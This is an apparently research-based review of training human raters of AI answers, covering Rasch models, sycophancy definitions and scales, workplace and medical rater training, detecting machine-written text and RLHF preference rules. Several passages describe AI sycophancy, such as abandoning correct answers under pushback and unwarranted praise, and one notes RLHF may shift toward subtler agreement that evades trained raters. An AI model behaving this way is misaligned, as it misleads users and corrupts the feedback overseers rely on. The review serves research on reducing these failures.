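Average scores raise a different problem. A rater who gives low scores may be strict, may have received poor answers, or may have been asked demanding questions about them. Rasch models, which come from educational and psychological testing, estimate these influences separately. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people's ratings of summaries. For each step up the rating scale, such as from 3 to 4, the model estimates the odds that a rater gives the higher score instead of the lower:

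log(odds) = quality of the text − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater − difficulty of the step

An item here is a quality that raters score, such as coherence. A difficult item is one on which even good texts rarely get high marks. If a rater who is equally likely to give a text a 3 or a 4 becomes stricter by one unit, the chance of choosing the 4 over the 3 falls from 50% to 27%. The model can estimate raters' severity only if they score some of the same answers, which is one use for a common pool like OpenAI's.

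A further term can show whether a rater is unusually strict or lenient in particular cases. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used such terms to study nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. A developer could add a similar term for agreeable answers and see whether it shrinks after training. General severity would not show this, because a rater could become stricter with every answer and still favour agreeable ones as much as before.

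If all raters overrate agreeable answers to the same degree, a Rasch model will score those answers as better. To detect a shared bias, researchers have to establish the quality of the test answers beforehand from another source. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar when they placed language models on a scale already fitted to human ratings. They also found that the models' ratings agreed closely on a question about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758) even though its five response options did not work in the intended order.

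### A fair test of training

Trainees may give the answers they think the trainer wants. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts that the psychologist Martin Orne began around 1960 to describe how people in experiments look for clues to what the researcher hopes to find and then try to be a "good subject". However, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling experienced online participants the hypothesis did not change their behaviour. It adds that earlier studies had found consistent effects only in small groups of students tested in person or when the clues were especially strong.

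Rater training gives trainees very strong clues about what to do on the test. They have just heard a trainer spend an hour on the dangers of flattery, and they may expect to lose work if they don't answer accordingly. Unannounced test pairs would weaken these clues, and if a trainee is only pretending to be sceptical, H will fall.

Researchers should assign raters to training at random, because those who volunteer may already be more careful. They also need an untrained group that takes the same tests, since people change between a first and second test even without training. In one of the Bad News experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, the control group became significantly more suspicious, by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 1.40 among players. Ideally the control group would spend the same time on another exercise, so that the comparison does not just measure the benefit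 of an hour's practice. The study by Kamali and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the analysts' improvement.

The first and second tests should use different pairs, with half the raters taking them in the opposite order. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that the game Bad News clearly improved discrimination, but everyone saw the same headlines before the game and the same new ones after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. However, each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, so it was a crude measure of any one person's discrimination.

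Small numbers would also make it hard to measure raters' judgement. In 50 ordinary pairs at the 80% rate, only ten have an agreeable answer that is worse, so a single different choice changes F by ten points. A test with equal numbers of pairs in which the agreeable answer is better and worse measures F more precisely, and the researcher can then recalculate accuracy for the mix that raters meet at work. This assumes that raters do not adjust to the mix, but they might. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's trust in true headlines when a test was evenly balanced but not when most items were false. Short tests also make it more likely that a rater will choose the agreeable answer every time, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of agreeable choices and 1 to the number of pairs, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

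To measure transfer, the test has to cover subjects that were not in the training. A rater who practised on the oak and other folk beliefs about weather may have learned some facts about weather, and questions on tax would show whether the rater had also learned anything more general. The test also needs ordinary pairs, not only pairs that differ in a single feature. The images on which Kamali and colleagues' analysts improved most were mainly portraits, perhaps because the lesson had drawn attention to waxy skin and other faults that are easy to see in a close-up.

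A retest some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts right after the lesson. They cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' discernment by 26.5% at first, but the effect did not persist.

### Who decides which answer is better?

H and F are only as accurate as the reference judgements used to decide which answer should have won. A researcher can look up the answer to a factual question, but even specialists disagree about what to penalise in tone, praise and personal advice.

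Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers in the field to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean that any one expert could stand in for the rest. The average across all 106 had a reliability of 0.960 because averaging so many ratings cancels out individual differences. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a panel of three, which is closer to the usual size of a reference panel for rater training, would reach only about 0.40.

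The experts gave their highest rating to a model that abandons a correct position when the user pushes back. They also recognised sycophancy toward a user's opinions whether it was open or subtle, with average ratings of 1.13 and 1.20. For behaviour toward the user as a person, openness mattered a great deal. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deferential language scored 0.21, close to neutral. The survey used one-line descriptions, and the experts might have agreed more about full conversations. Even so, an instruction to "penalise sycophancy" leaves each rater to decide whether a gentle tone counts. Guidelines that name particular behaviours would leave less to interpretation.

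A badly written rubric can teach raters to mark down courteous answers. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took human replies to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive. Being receptive means showing that you understand the other person's view while remaining willing to disagree, as when someone says "I can understand why you like the poem" and then lists its flaws. The rewrites reached the same verdict as the originals in 97.9% of cases. Yet they scored much higher on a set of common measures of sycophancy, which cover validation, positivity, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing, and almost all of them counted as validating.

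The researchers then showed 200 people original and rewritten replies, all of which told the user they were in the wrong. People rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who agreed that the user was at fault preferred them just as clearly. Replies written by language models were already fairly receptive, and rewriting them added only 0.13 points. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have been more fluent, so fluency bias could explain some of the preference. But a rater who marked these replies down for flattery would be wrong, because the replies plainly told users that they had behaved badly.

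Courtesy and deference are sometimes hard to distinguish. When Isley and colleagues instructed two models to be more receptive, both also began to side with the user more. This did not happen when the models first settled on a judgement and then revised only the wording. A rubric could use the same order by having raters write down what an answer concludes before they consider how it is phrased.

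Isley and colleagues also measured deference without needing to know the right verdict. They gave a model the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked whether it judged the user more leniently in the first. This is useful because popular verdicts are an unreliable reference. Even when the top Reddit comment and a model had both found the user at fault, participants disagreed 27% of the time.

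*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to give researchers a validated measure of sycophancy in conversations with no right answer. To develop it, the team had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The team began with 30 statements and kept eight, each scored from 1 to 5. Three measure uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. Three measure obsequiousness, including "Showed excessive flattery", and two measure excitement. In two samples, chatbots told to flatter and agree scored 4.09 and 3.94, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for chatbots told to challenge the user.

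People therefore notice the difference between a flattering chatbot and a challenging one, but the scale has no item on whether the agreement was deserved. A chatbot that supports a user who happens to be right still gets a high score for uncritical agreement. The three parts also relate differently to trust, since people trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. Higher total scores went with more perceived empathy. Training raters to prefer answers with low scores could produce something like Programme A. The scale is better suited to checking the test material, for example to confirm that one answer in a pair comes across as more flattering. Even this use is limited, because everyone who helped to develop the scale was judging someone else's conversation, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to see when it is aimed at oneself.

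## What has rater training achieved in other professions?

Psychologists were training managers to rate their staff long before people began rating chatbot answers. In laboratory experiments, people score more accurately after learning a shared standard and practising with it. Warning them about common rating errors changes the pattern of their scores but improves accuracy much less. Trials with working doctors and surgeons have been less encouraging.

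### Learning to avoid errors

In a typical staff appraisal, a supervisor scores each employee on several qualities, such as planning and handling conflict. Many supervisors give nearly everyone favourable scores, which psychologists call leniency. Supervisors may also show the halo effect, where a general impression of an employee affects every score, so that a charming salesperson gets high marks for paperwork too. Fluency bias seems closely related, since a polished answer can get credit for accuracy it lacks.

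Rater error training teaches people to recognise and avoid errors such as leniency and halo. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) traces the method to the 1940s, when trainers defined these errors and told supervisors not to commit them. In 1975, Latham, Wexley and Pursell designed a workshop that added practice. Trainees scored a person on videotape and then heard how prone they were to each error. They reduced their errors more than people who had only discussed the subject, and the effect seemed to last for six months.

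Most of these early studies identified errors from the scores alone. A high average counted as leniency, and similar scores for different qualities counted as halo. But a firm that hires carefully and loses its weakest staff should have many good employees, and someone who plans well may also write well. Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 on three qualities. An untrained supervisor who gives 6, 6 and 6 is wrong by one point in total. After error training, the same supervisor might give 6, 4 and 3, which looks less lenient and less affected by halo but is wrong by four points.

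In 1980, Bernardin and Pence tested whether error training made raters more accurate by comparing students' scores with target scores from an independent group. As Stamoulis recounts, the training lowered the average score and made scores for different qualities less alike, but it left trainees less accurate than untrained people. Bernardin and Buckley argued a year later that trainees had learned a new habit of giving low and varied scores regardless of performance. They also suspected that the purpose of the training was so obvious that trainees gave the scores they thought the experimenter wanted. Raters of AI systems could similarly learn to reject friendly answers without getting better at spotting bad ones.

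Other experiments found that error training made little difference to accuracy. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), the psychologist Walter Borman adapted the workshop for students, who scored videotapes of actors performing two jobs, using five kinds of rating scale. The training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of error and measures of accuracy. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about accuracy from how lenient or uniform the scores are.

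### Learning a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching supervisors what good and bad work looks like. In their method, frame-of-reference training, trainees first read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then read three short accounts of someone doing the job, which workers and supervisors have already rated as outstanding, average and unsatisfactory. Each trainee scores all three on scales that describe the behaviour expected at each level, and writes down their reasons. The trainer then gives and explains the correct scores, and the group discusses any differences. Later versions mostly use videos and take the correct scores from experts.

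Learning a standard may help raters little unless they practise applying it. In Bernardin and Pence's experiment, another group spent 45 minutes on a lecture about fair rating and a discussion of the qualities that matter in the job, with examples of high, medium and low performance. These students, who did not practise or receive feedback, rated more accurately than those who had taken error training, but no more accurately than untrained students. In 1984, McIntyre, Smith and Hassett added one practice video with feedback to a 30-minute session, and their trainees were more accurate than both comparison groups.

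Stamoulis points out that in several of these comparisons, only the frame-of-reference groups had practice and feedback, and in some experiments their training also lasted longer. The extra practice alone might explain some of their advantage.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, largely avoided this problem. She randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training was an early form of frame-of-reference training. All the programmes lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos. Students in accuracy training reviewed the definitions of five qualities and the behaviour that earned each score, then rated the videos and learned how close their ratings were to the experts' ratings. Students in error training rated the same videos and discussed halo, leniency and other errors in their scores.

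Everyone then rated six more videos of a manager talking with a problem employee, on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares the students' scores with the average scores of 14 experts. The correlation column shows how well students tracked the differences between managers, even if their scores were too high or too low overall.

| Training | Average distance from expert scores | Approximate correlation with expert scores | Average overrating |
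|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Accuracy training brought students' scores about 0.4 points closer to the experts' scores. It also removed their leniency, although it had focused on the standard rather than the error. Error training did not reduce leniency or bring scores significantly closer to the right level, but it did have some benefits. Students spread out their scores more, their scores correlated better with the experts' scores, and the relationships between their scores for different qualities became more like those in the experts' scores.

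The correlation was worse for students who received both error training and accuracy training than for those who received accuracy training alone. Several students in the combined group said they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to rate some managers more uniformly. The combined group had also received twice as much information in the same time, so Pulakos could not tell whether the warnings or the crowded session had caused the worse result. A programme that teaches AI raters to check claims and also warns them about flattery could have either problem.

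Accuracy training helped with three of the five qualities but made no significant difference to scores for building rapport or motivating the employee. Pulakos suggested that the descriptions of good behaviour for these two were too vague. A viewer can check for one sign of developing the employee well, setting dates to discuss progress, but one sign of good rapport was discussing problems "in a warm and supportive manner", which leaves the viewer to decide what counts as warm. OpenAI's leaked requirement that replies be "appropriately warm" may have the same weakness. Pulakos had originally planned to teach seven qualities but dropped two because students in trial sessions could not absorb them all in the time available.

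### How large is the improvement?

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier experiments. They compared error training, frame-of-reference training, training that familiarises people with the qualities they will score, and training in how to observe and record behaviour. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trainee would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained people.

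Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) drew on more than four times as many studies in *Rater training revisited* and found a smaller average improvement of 0.50 standard deviations. That would put the average trainee ahead of about 69% of untrained people, which is still a useful gain from a session that often lasts less than two hours.

The size of the gain depends on what researchers mean by accuracy. Cronbach showed in 1955 that the gap between a rater's scores and the correct ones can be divided into four parts:

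average (rater's score − correct score)² = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

Elevation (E) is the error in the rater's overall level. A supervisor who rates every employee one point too high on every quality has an E of 1 and no other error. Differential elevation (DE) is the error in judging how far employees stand above or below one another overall. Stereotype accuracy (SA) is the error in judging which qualities the group as a whole is better or worse at. Differential accuracy (DA) is the error in judging each employee's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A smaller number is better for all four.

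In Stamoulis's own experiment, frame-of-reference training improved the last three parts. The experiment also tested Bernardin and Buckley's idea that supervisors with unusual standards would benefit most, but accuracy did not improve as they predicted. Developers may therefore gain little by reserving the training for raters who disagree with everyone else, though one experiment is weak evidence for that.

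Roch and colleagues found that the training most improved behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed and remembered, and Borman's version of differential accuracy, which is the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct ones. As Stamoulis notes, this correlation ignores the distance between the two sets of scores, so a rater can do well on it while scoring everyone far too high.

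How well training works may also depend on the rating scale. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that raters agreed more with each other when their training matched the scale they used. Depending on the scale, raters judge either how effective someone's behaviour was or how often it occurred. People who learn to rate AI systems by scoring single answers out of seven may likewise need separate practice at choosing between two answers.

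### Appraisal at work

Most of these experiments used students who scored strangers on video, often right after training. In Hedge and Kavanagh's 1988 study, which Stamoulis describes, university supervisors received two days of training. Training of the frame-of-reference type produced a limited increase in accuracy, and error training reduced it. The supervisors whose accuracy improved also showed more halo than before, so a researcher who measured only rating errors would have concluded that the training had failed.

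Some psychologists doubt that either method has much improved appraisals at work. Pulakos, in *Background to the Debate*, introduces a 2015 conference debate about whether firms should stop rating their staff. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane, whom the organisers had assigned to argue against ratings, acknowledged that trainees follow advice about errors a little more closely and agree a little more on standards, but denied that training had markedly improved ratings in organisations. They noted that scores from two sets of raters at work usually correlate in the 0.50s.

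The sceptics argued that supervisors can already rate accurately but have other goals. Most large firms link pay to ratings, so a supervisor who gives an honest low score may cost a colleague money and make an enemy. More instruction would not change that. People who rate AI models do not have to work beside them afterwards, but they have their own reasons to rate carelessly, as the contractor who chose answers at random shows. The sceptics' case is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, accuracy is very difficult to measure outside controlled experiments.

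### Doctors judging doctors

Medical schools and hospitals have run randomised trials with experienced raters. In the mini clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), a senior doctor watches a trainee doctor with a patient and scores skills such as interviewing and physical examination. In *Effect of rater training on reliability and accuracy of mini-CEX scores*, Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 31 clinic supervisors to an immediate or a delayed workshop. The workshop combined all four approaches that Woehr and Huffcutt compared, using lectures, videos and discussion.

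Training did not improve the accuracy of the supervisors' scores or the agreement between them. Agreement on videotaped encounters rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the workshop group and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting for the workshop. Yet average confidence in using the exercise rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 6 after the workshop, in an analysis that included 21 more supervisors who had attended without random assignment. Raters can evidently feel more capable after training without scoring any better, so a developer should not rely on their reports of how useful it was.

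The results from real encounters looked better, with reliability across all the supervisors rising from 0.18 before the workshop to 0.34 after it. Reliability here is the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between trainee doctors, and the rest is error. But the typical size of the error hardly changed, while the variance between trainees rose from about 0.22 to 0.52 times the error variance. The supervisors may have begun to distinguish more clearly between good and weak trainees, or the trainees they saw later may have differed more. The study had no untrained comparison group, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

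Holmboe, Hawkins and Huot (2004) obtained a different result in *Effects of Training in Direct Observation of Medical Residents' Clinical Competence*, a trial with 40 teaching doctors from 16 training programmes. The trained group practised with actors playing patients and with stand-in trainee doctors, as well as with videos. Eight months later, the trained doctors scored nine videotaped encounters more strictly than the untrained group. The difference remained significant for interviewing and physical examination after the researchers adjusted for how strictly each doctor had scored at the start.

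Eight months is a long time for a training effect to last, and the live practice may have helped. But stricter scores are better only if the untrained doctors were too lenient, and a difference in average scores does not show whether they were. Cook and colleagues found no such change, but the trials also differed in length of follow-up and type of practice, so comparing them cannot show why their results differed.

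Frame-of-reference training also had no significant effect on agreement between raters in a simpler medical task. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none and asked them to assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The study measured agreement with four assessment tools, both soon after training and later. One plausible reason for the result is that surgeons already know what a good knot looks like, whereas the students in appraisal experiments had to learn an unfamiliar standard. Raters who check whether an answer flatters the user may also have to learn an unfamiliar standard.

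### Examiners of writing

Language examiners have to judge essays whose fluency may not match the quality of their arguments. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight new raters who scored essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping sets of essays before and after training, and Weigle used a Rasch model to separate each rater's severity from the quality of the essays.

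Before training, the new examiners were generally harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Both differences were smaller after training. Most examiners became more consistent, so a model that accounted for their severity could predict their scores better. But some were still significantly harsher than others. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from scoring more essays.

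Lasting differences in severity are a serious problem for a student whose essay goes to a harsh examiner. They matter less when a rater compares two AI answers, because someone who marks both down by a point still prefers the same one. Consistency matters more, since a rater who applies a different standard to each pair will produce noisy labels, though a consistent rater can still choose the wrong answer.

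### Training against bias in general

Another approach tries to improve judgement without teaching a standard for any particular job. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A second covered three others. The game gave players practice and personal feedback, while the video explained the biases and how to reduce them.

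The game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the video reduced it by about 19% at both times. These percentages come from tests of the biases that the session had taught, so they do not directly show how people would decide when nothing reminded them of the lesson.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for that kind of transfer in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave the training to 290 graduate students who also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The course timetable determined whether students took the training before or after the case, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis.

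Because the test was unannounced, these students had less reason to perform for the trainer than participants in most studies of rater training. But each student made only one decision, and the timetable did not assign students truly at random. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only about a dozen adequate studies in this area, and almost all of them tested whether effects last, not whether they transfer. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to expect such interventions to substantially improve real-life decisions.

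Training against confirmation bias teaches raters to look for evidence against their own opinions, so it could help them judge answers they already agree with. A rater who believes the oak is safe, for example, might look up lightning strikes. Whether the training would help with a confident answer is less clear when the rater has no opinion on the subject, because the difficulty then is finding the error.

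### Applying these results to AI answers

The appraisal experiments suggest that raters should practise on worked cases, see the correct verdicts and learn the reasons for them. This requires trainers to know the correct verdicts. Pulakos used videos that other researchers had made from scripts, with intended scores for each manager. Experts studied the scripts before rating the videos, and their agreement on each quality was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. People who train raters of AI systems can do something similar with facts by planting a known error in one answer. They can't script a correct verdict on whether praise is excessive when specialists disagree as widely as the researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed.

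AI raters also judge a wider range of material. Pulakos's students learned to judge five qualities of one kind of meeting and then watched more meetings of the same kind, whereas an AI rater may read about tax, heart drugs and a family quarrel in one afternoon. A frame of reference for checking factual claims might work across all of these, but the appraisal results do not show that it would.

The actors in the videos also followed a script and gained nothing from a high score. Real employees and exam candidates try to impress, but they usually can't test thousands of approaches on the person who scores them. RLHF can try that many against a reward model, and it may reinforce whatever still appeals to raters after their training. If raters learn to discount compliments, for example, the model could shift to subtler agreement that their practice examples never covered. Appraisal trainers could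 use a fixed set of videos, but trainers of AI raters would have to keep adding examples from the latest model.

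## Has training people to judge AI outputs changed their judgements?

Training has changed how people judge AI outputs in a few experiments, but the gains were either small or confined to a simple game with a known right answer. The most direct test would randomly assign some raters to training in how to resist agreeable, confident or long answers, then compare their preference labels with those of untrained raters. The experiments below taught related skills, such as recognising machine-written text or applying a fixed rule to moves in a game. In several of them, pay, the wording of a question or the choice of raters could explain part of the apparent effect of training.

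### Learning to spot machine-written text

Before ChatGPT, researchers often tested language models by asking people whether a text seemed human. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to make these judgements more accurate with a short lesson. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes by human writers, then generated 50 more of each with GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Workers on Mechanical Turk read five stories, five articles or five recipes and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

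Untrained workers correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote a passage 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Others who judged text from the older GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. The workers judged almost two-thirds of the passages to be human-written, although only half were. Of the 150 explanations the researchers read, 45 mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation and 24 mentioned style or tone. Workers often cited the same feature to support opposite conclusions. Many also underestimated AI's abilities, including one who wrote that its grammar is usually terrible.

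The researchers then gave new workers one of three lessons before the same task. The first was instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. In the examples lesson, workers judged three practice passages and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each. In the comparison lesson, workers saw each practice passage beside one from the other source, written from the same prompt, and had to pick out the machine's. Each lesson went to 390 people, 130 each for stories, news and recipes. The last two columns below are averages across the three kinds of text.

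| Lesson | Accuracy | Machine-written passages recognised | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only the examples lesson produced a significant overall gain. Accuracy rose from 48% to 57% for stories, from 51% to 53% for news and from 50% to 56% for recipes, but none of these increases was significant by itself. The untrained workers came from the earlier run of the experiment, so some of the difference could be due to who took the job.

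Recognising more machine-written passages is an improvement only if false alarms on human-written passages do not rise by as much. The published averages imply that untrained workers called about 36% of human-written passages machine-generated, the same as their rate for machine-generated passages. The false-alarm rate was about 39% after the examples lesson and about 45% after the comparison lesson, so much of the comparison group's apparent progress came from a greater willingness to call any passage machine-generated. Sensitivity (d'), the signal-detection measure of how well people tell the two kinds of passage apart, rose from about zero to roughly 0.3 with examples and 0.1 with comparisons.

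Confidence grew more than accuracy. Workers who had the examples lesson gave a "definitely" answer about 14 percentage points more often than untrained workers, but their accuracy was five points higher. The doctors in the mini-CEX trial also felt more capable after a workshop that had not improved their scores.

The examples lesson had a larger effect on what people wrote about. Comments on the form of a passage, such as its grammar or style, fell from 47% to 33% of the total, while comments on its content rose from 25% to 50%. Comments about what machines can or cannot do fell from 28% to 18%. Training against fluency bias aims for this kind of shift from form to content. But these workers had just read three sample explanations, and some may have imitated them without reading the passages any differently. Workers who did focus on content could still reach the wrong verdict.

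Clark and colleagues had planned a fourth lesson, in which workers would rewrite machine-generated text to make it more human. They dropped it because fewer than 30% of workers finished and they had to reject more than half of the work. Demanding exercises may need better-paid raters on longer contracts. Clark and colleagues recommended training with examples for anyone who has to use small batches of crowdwork, and suggested that qualified evaluators with longer training might do better.

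### Practice, pay and experience

Three practice passages may be too few. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) followed students who practised for much longer. The students, from two sections of an AI course at the University of Pennsylvania, played a game in which a passage appeared one sentence at a time. A person had written the opening, and in about nine rounds out of ten a language model had written the rest. Players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for stopping there, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early.

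One section received basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour of play. The other received a detailed guide that listed typical model errors and showed annotated examples, and it earned credit in proportion to its points. Players' scores did not improve with more rounds in the first section (a correlation of −0.06) but did in the second (0.42).

The game revealed the true author of every sentence after each round, so the first section had practice with feedback, but this was evidently not enough. The second section had both a guide and a reason to use it, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers also did not assign individual students to the two conditions at random. In an exit survey, the best predictor of players' scores was whether they said they had read the guide, but keen students are more likely to read guides and may have scored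 higher anyway.

Several studies of frame-of-reference training had a similar problem. The game suggests that feedback may do little unless somebody explains it or it has consequences. A developer who tells raters which unannounced test items they missed could add an explanation and a bonus for improvement. But raters could exploit a bonus for rejecting flattering errors, just as a few students collected points without reading by always choosing the last sentence. The researchers had to filter out the suspicious answers.

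Long experience can make people very good at recognising AI-written text without any training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked freelancers whether a person or a language model had written each of 60 articles. Four never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. On average, they labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. A fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and they did nearly as well on the same articles.

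These five experts caught 93% of the AI articles in that first batch and mistook only 3 to 4% of the human ones for AI. They then judged four more batches, including articles from newer models and articles that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. Nobody had trained them or told them which articles they had got wrong. The four inexperienced freelancers had rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39.

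Some experts made large errors that did not show in the group's vote. One, who relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models overuse, caught only 80% of the articles by Anthropic's Claude and wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in that batch as AI-written. Another caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro. This expert treated informality as a sign of a human author, and missed every o1-Pro article when the researchers told the model to write in a more human way. People can learn cues that are reliable for one model and apply them to another where they fail, so training examples for raters would go out of date.

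Recognising AI authorship is a different skill from judging quality. When a rater compares two answers to the question about the oak, a machine has usually written both, so knowing this doesn't help the rater choose. Several of the best cues, such as frequent use of "crucial" or an upbeat but vague conclusion, are irrelevant to whether a tree is safe in a thunderstorm. A rater trained to notice them might mark down a correct answer because it sounds like AI. The detection studies are more useful as evidence about learning. People improved little after a lesson of a few minutes, while those who had worked closely with the material for months noticed things that others missed.

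### Learning a rule for choosing

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied a task closer to a rater's work. They trained people to choose between two short paths through a grid, in a game about a delivery van, and checked whether the resulting labels changed. Each move on an ordinary road loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The researchers wanted people to turn this scoring into choices in a particular way, because the program that learns from the labels relies on an assumption about how people choose. They were not trying to change what people wanted from the van.

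They taught two rules. The score rule prefers the path that has earned more points so far. The regret rule prefers the path that has given up less of the best score the van could have reached:

regret = best score available from the start − (score so far + best score still available from the end of the path)

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. Its best possible total is 45, from five ordinary moves at −1 each and then the reward of 50. One path takes three moves away and sideways, picks up a coin, and ends seven moves from the destination. Its score so far is −2, and the van can still earn at most 44, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 44) = 3. The other path takes three moves straight toward the destination. Its score so far is −3, but the van can still earn 48, so its regret is 0. The first path ranks higher under the score rule, and the second ranks higher under the regret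 rule.

In training, participants first learned how the game worked, calculated the relevant quantity for several paths and received feedback on their answers. Next they labelled six pairs without guidance, read the rule and a worked example, and labelled six more with an explanation after each. The researchers then warned them about the most likely confusion. For example, they told participants learning the score rule not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score well later. After six final practice pairs, participants labelled 50 pairs on a map reserved for the test, with no feedback.

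A control group learned the game and saw the running score, but nobody told them how to choose. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the groups and replaced those who failed a comprehension or attention test, until each group had ten people. The table shows how often people's labels matched each rule in this experiment and in three others by the same team, each with its own control group.

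| What the researchers changed | Match with score rule | Match with regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training, tested in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, tested in a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Relevant numbers shown beside each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

In each cell, the figure on the left is for the control group. Training significantly increased the match with both rules in the game that people had practised. Participants followed the score rule even though they agreed with it only some of the time. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they answered 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. Training can therefore get people to apply a standard they would not have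 chosen themselves, which a developer would need to do if raters like flattery.

The new game was about a spaceship, with different scenery and scoring. The score rule transferred to it very well, but the regret rule did not transfer at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a laborious calculation and then a second game tired people. People who learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused than those who learned the score rule, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 out of 7, against 1.2, so they can't have been exhausted. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed the regret rule 73% of the time.

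Of the experiments described here, this one is closest to a randomised trial of rater training, but it has several weaknesses. The trained groups were asked a different question from the control group. People who had learned the score rule were asked which path had the highest score so far, while the control group was asked which path they preferred. Part of the improvement may come from the question, which nearly states the rule. Each group had only ten people, and the statistical tests treated their roughly 500 labels as independent, although labels from the same person tend to be similar. The comprehension test also removed people unevenly. It excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the group that learned the score rule, but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the regret rule.

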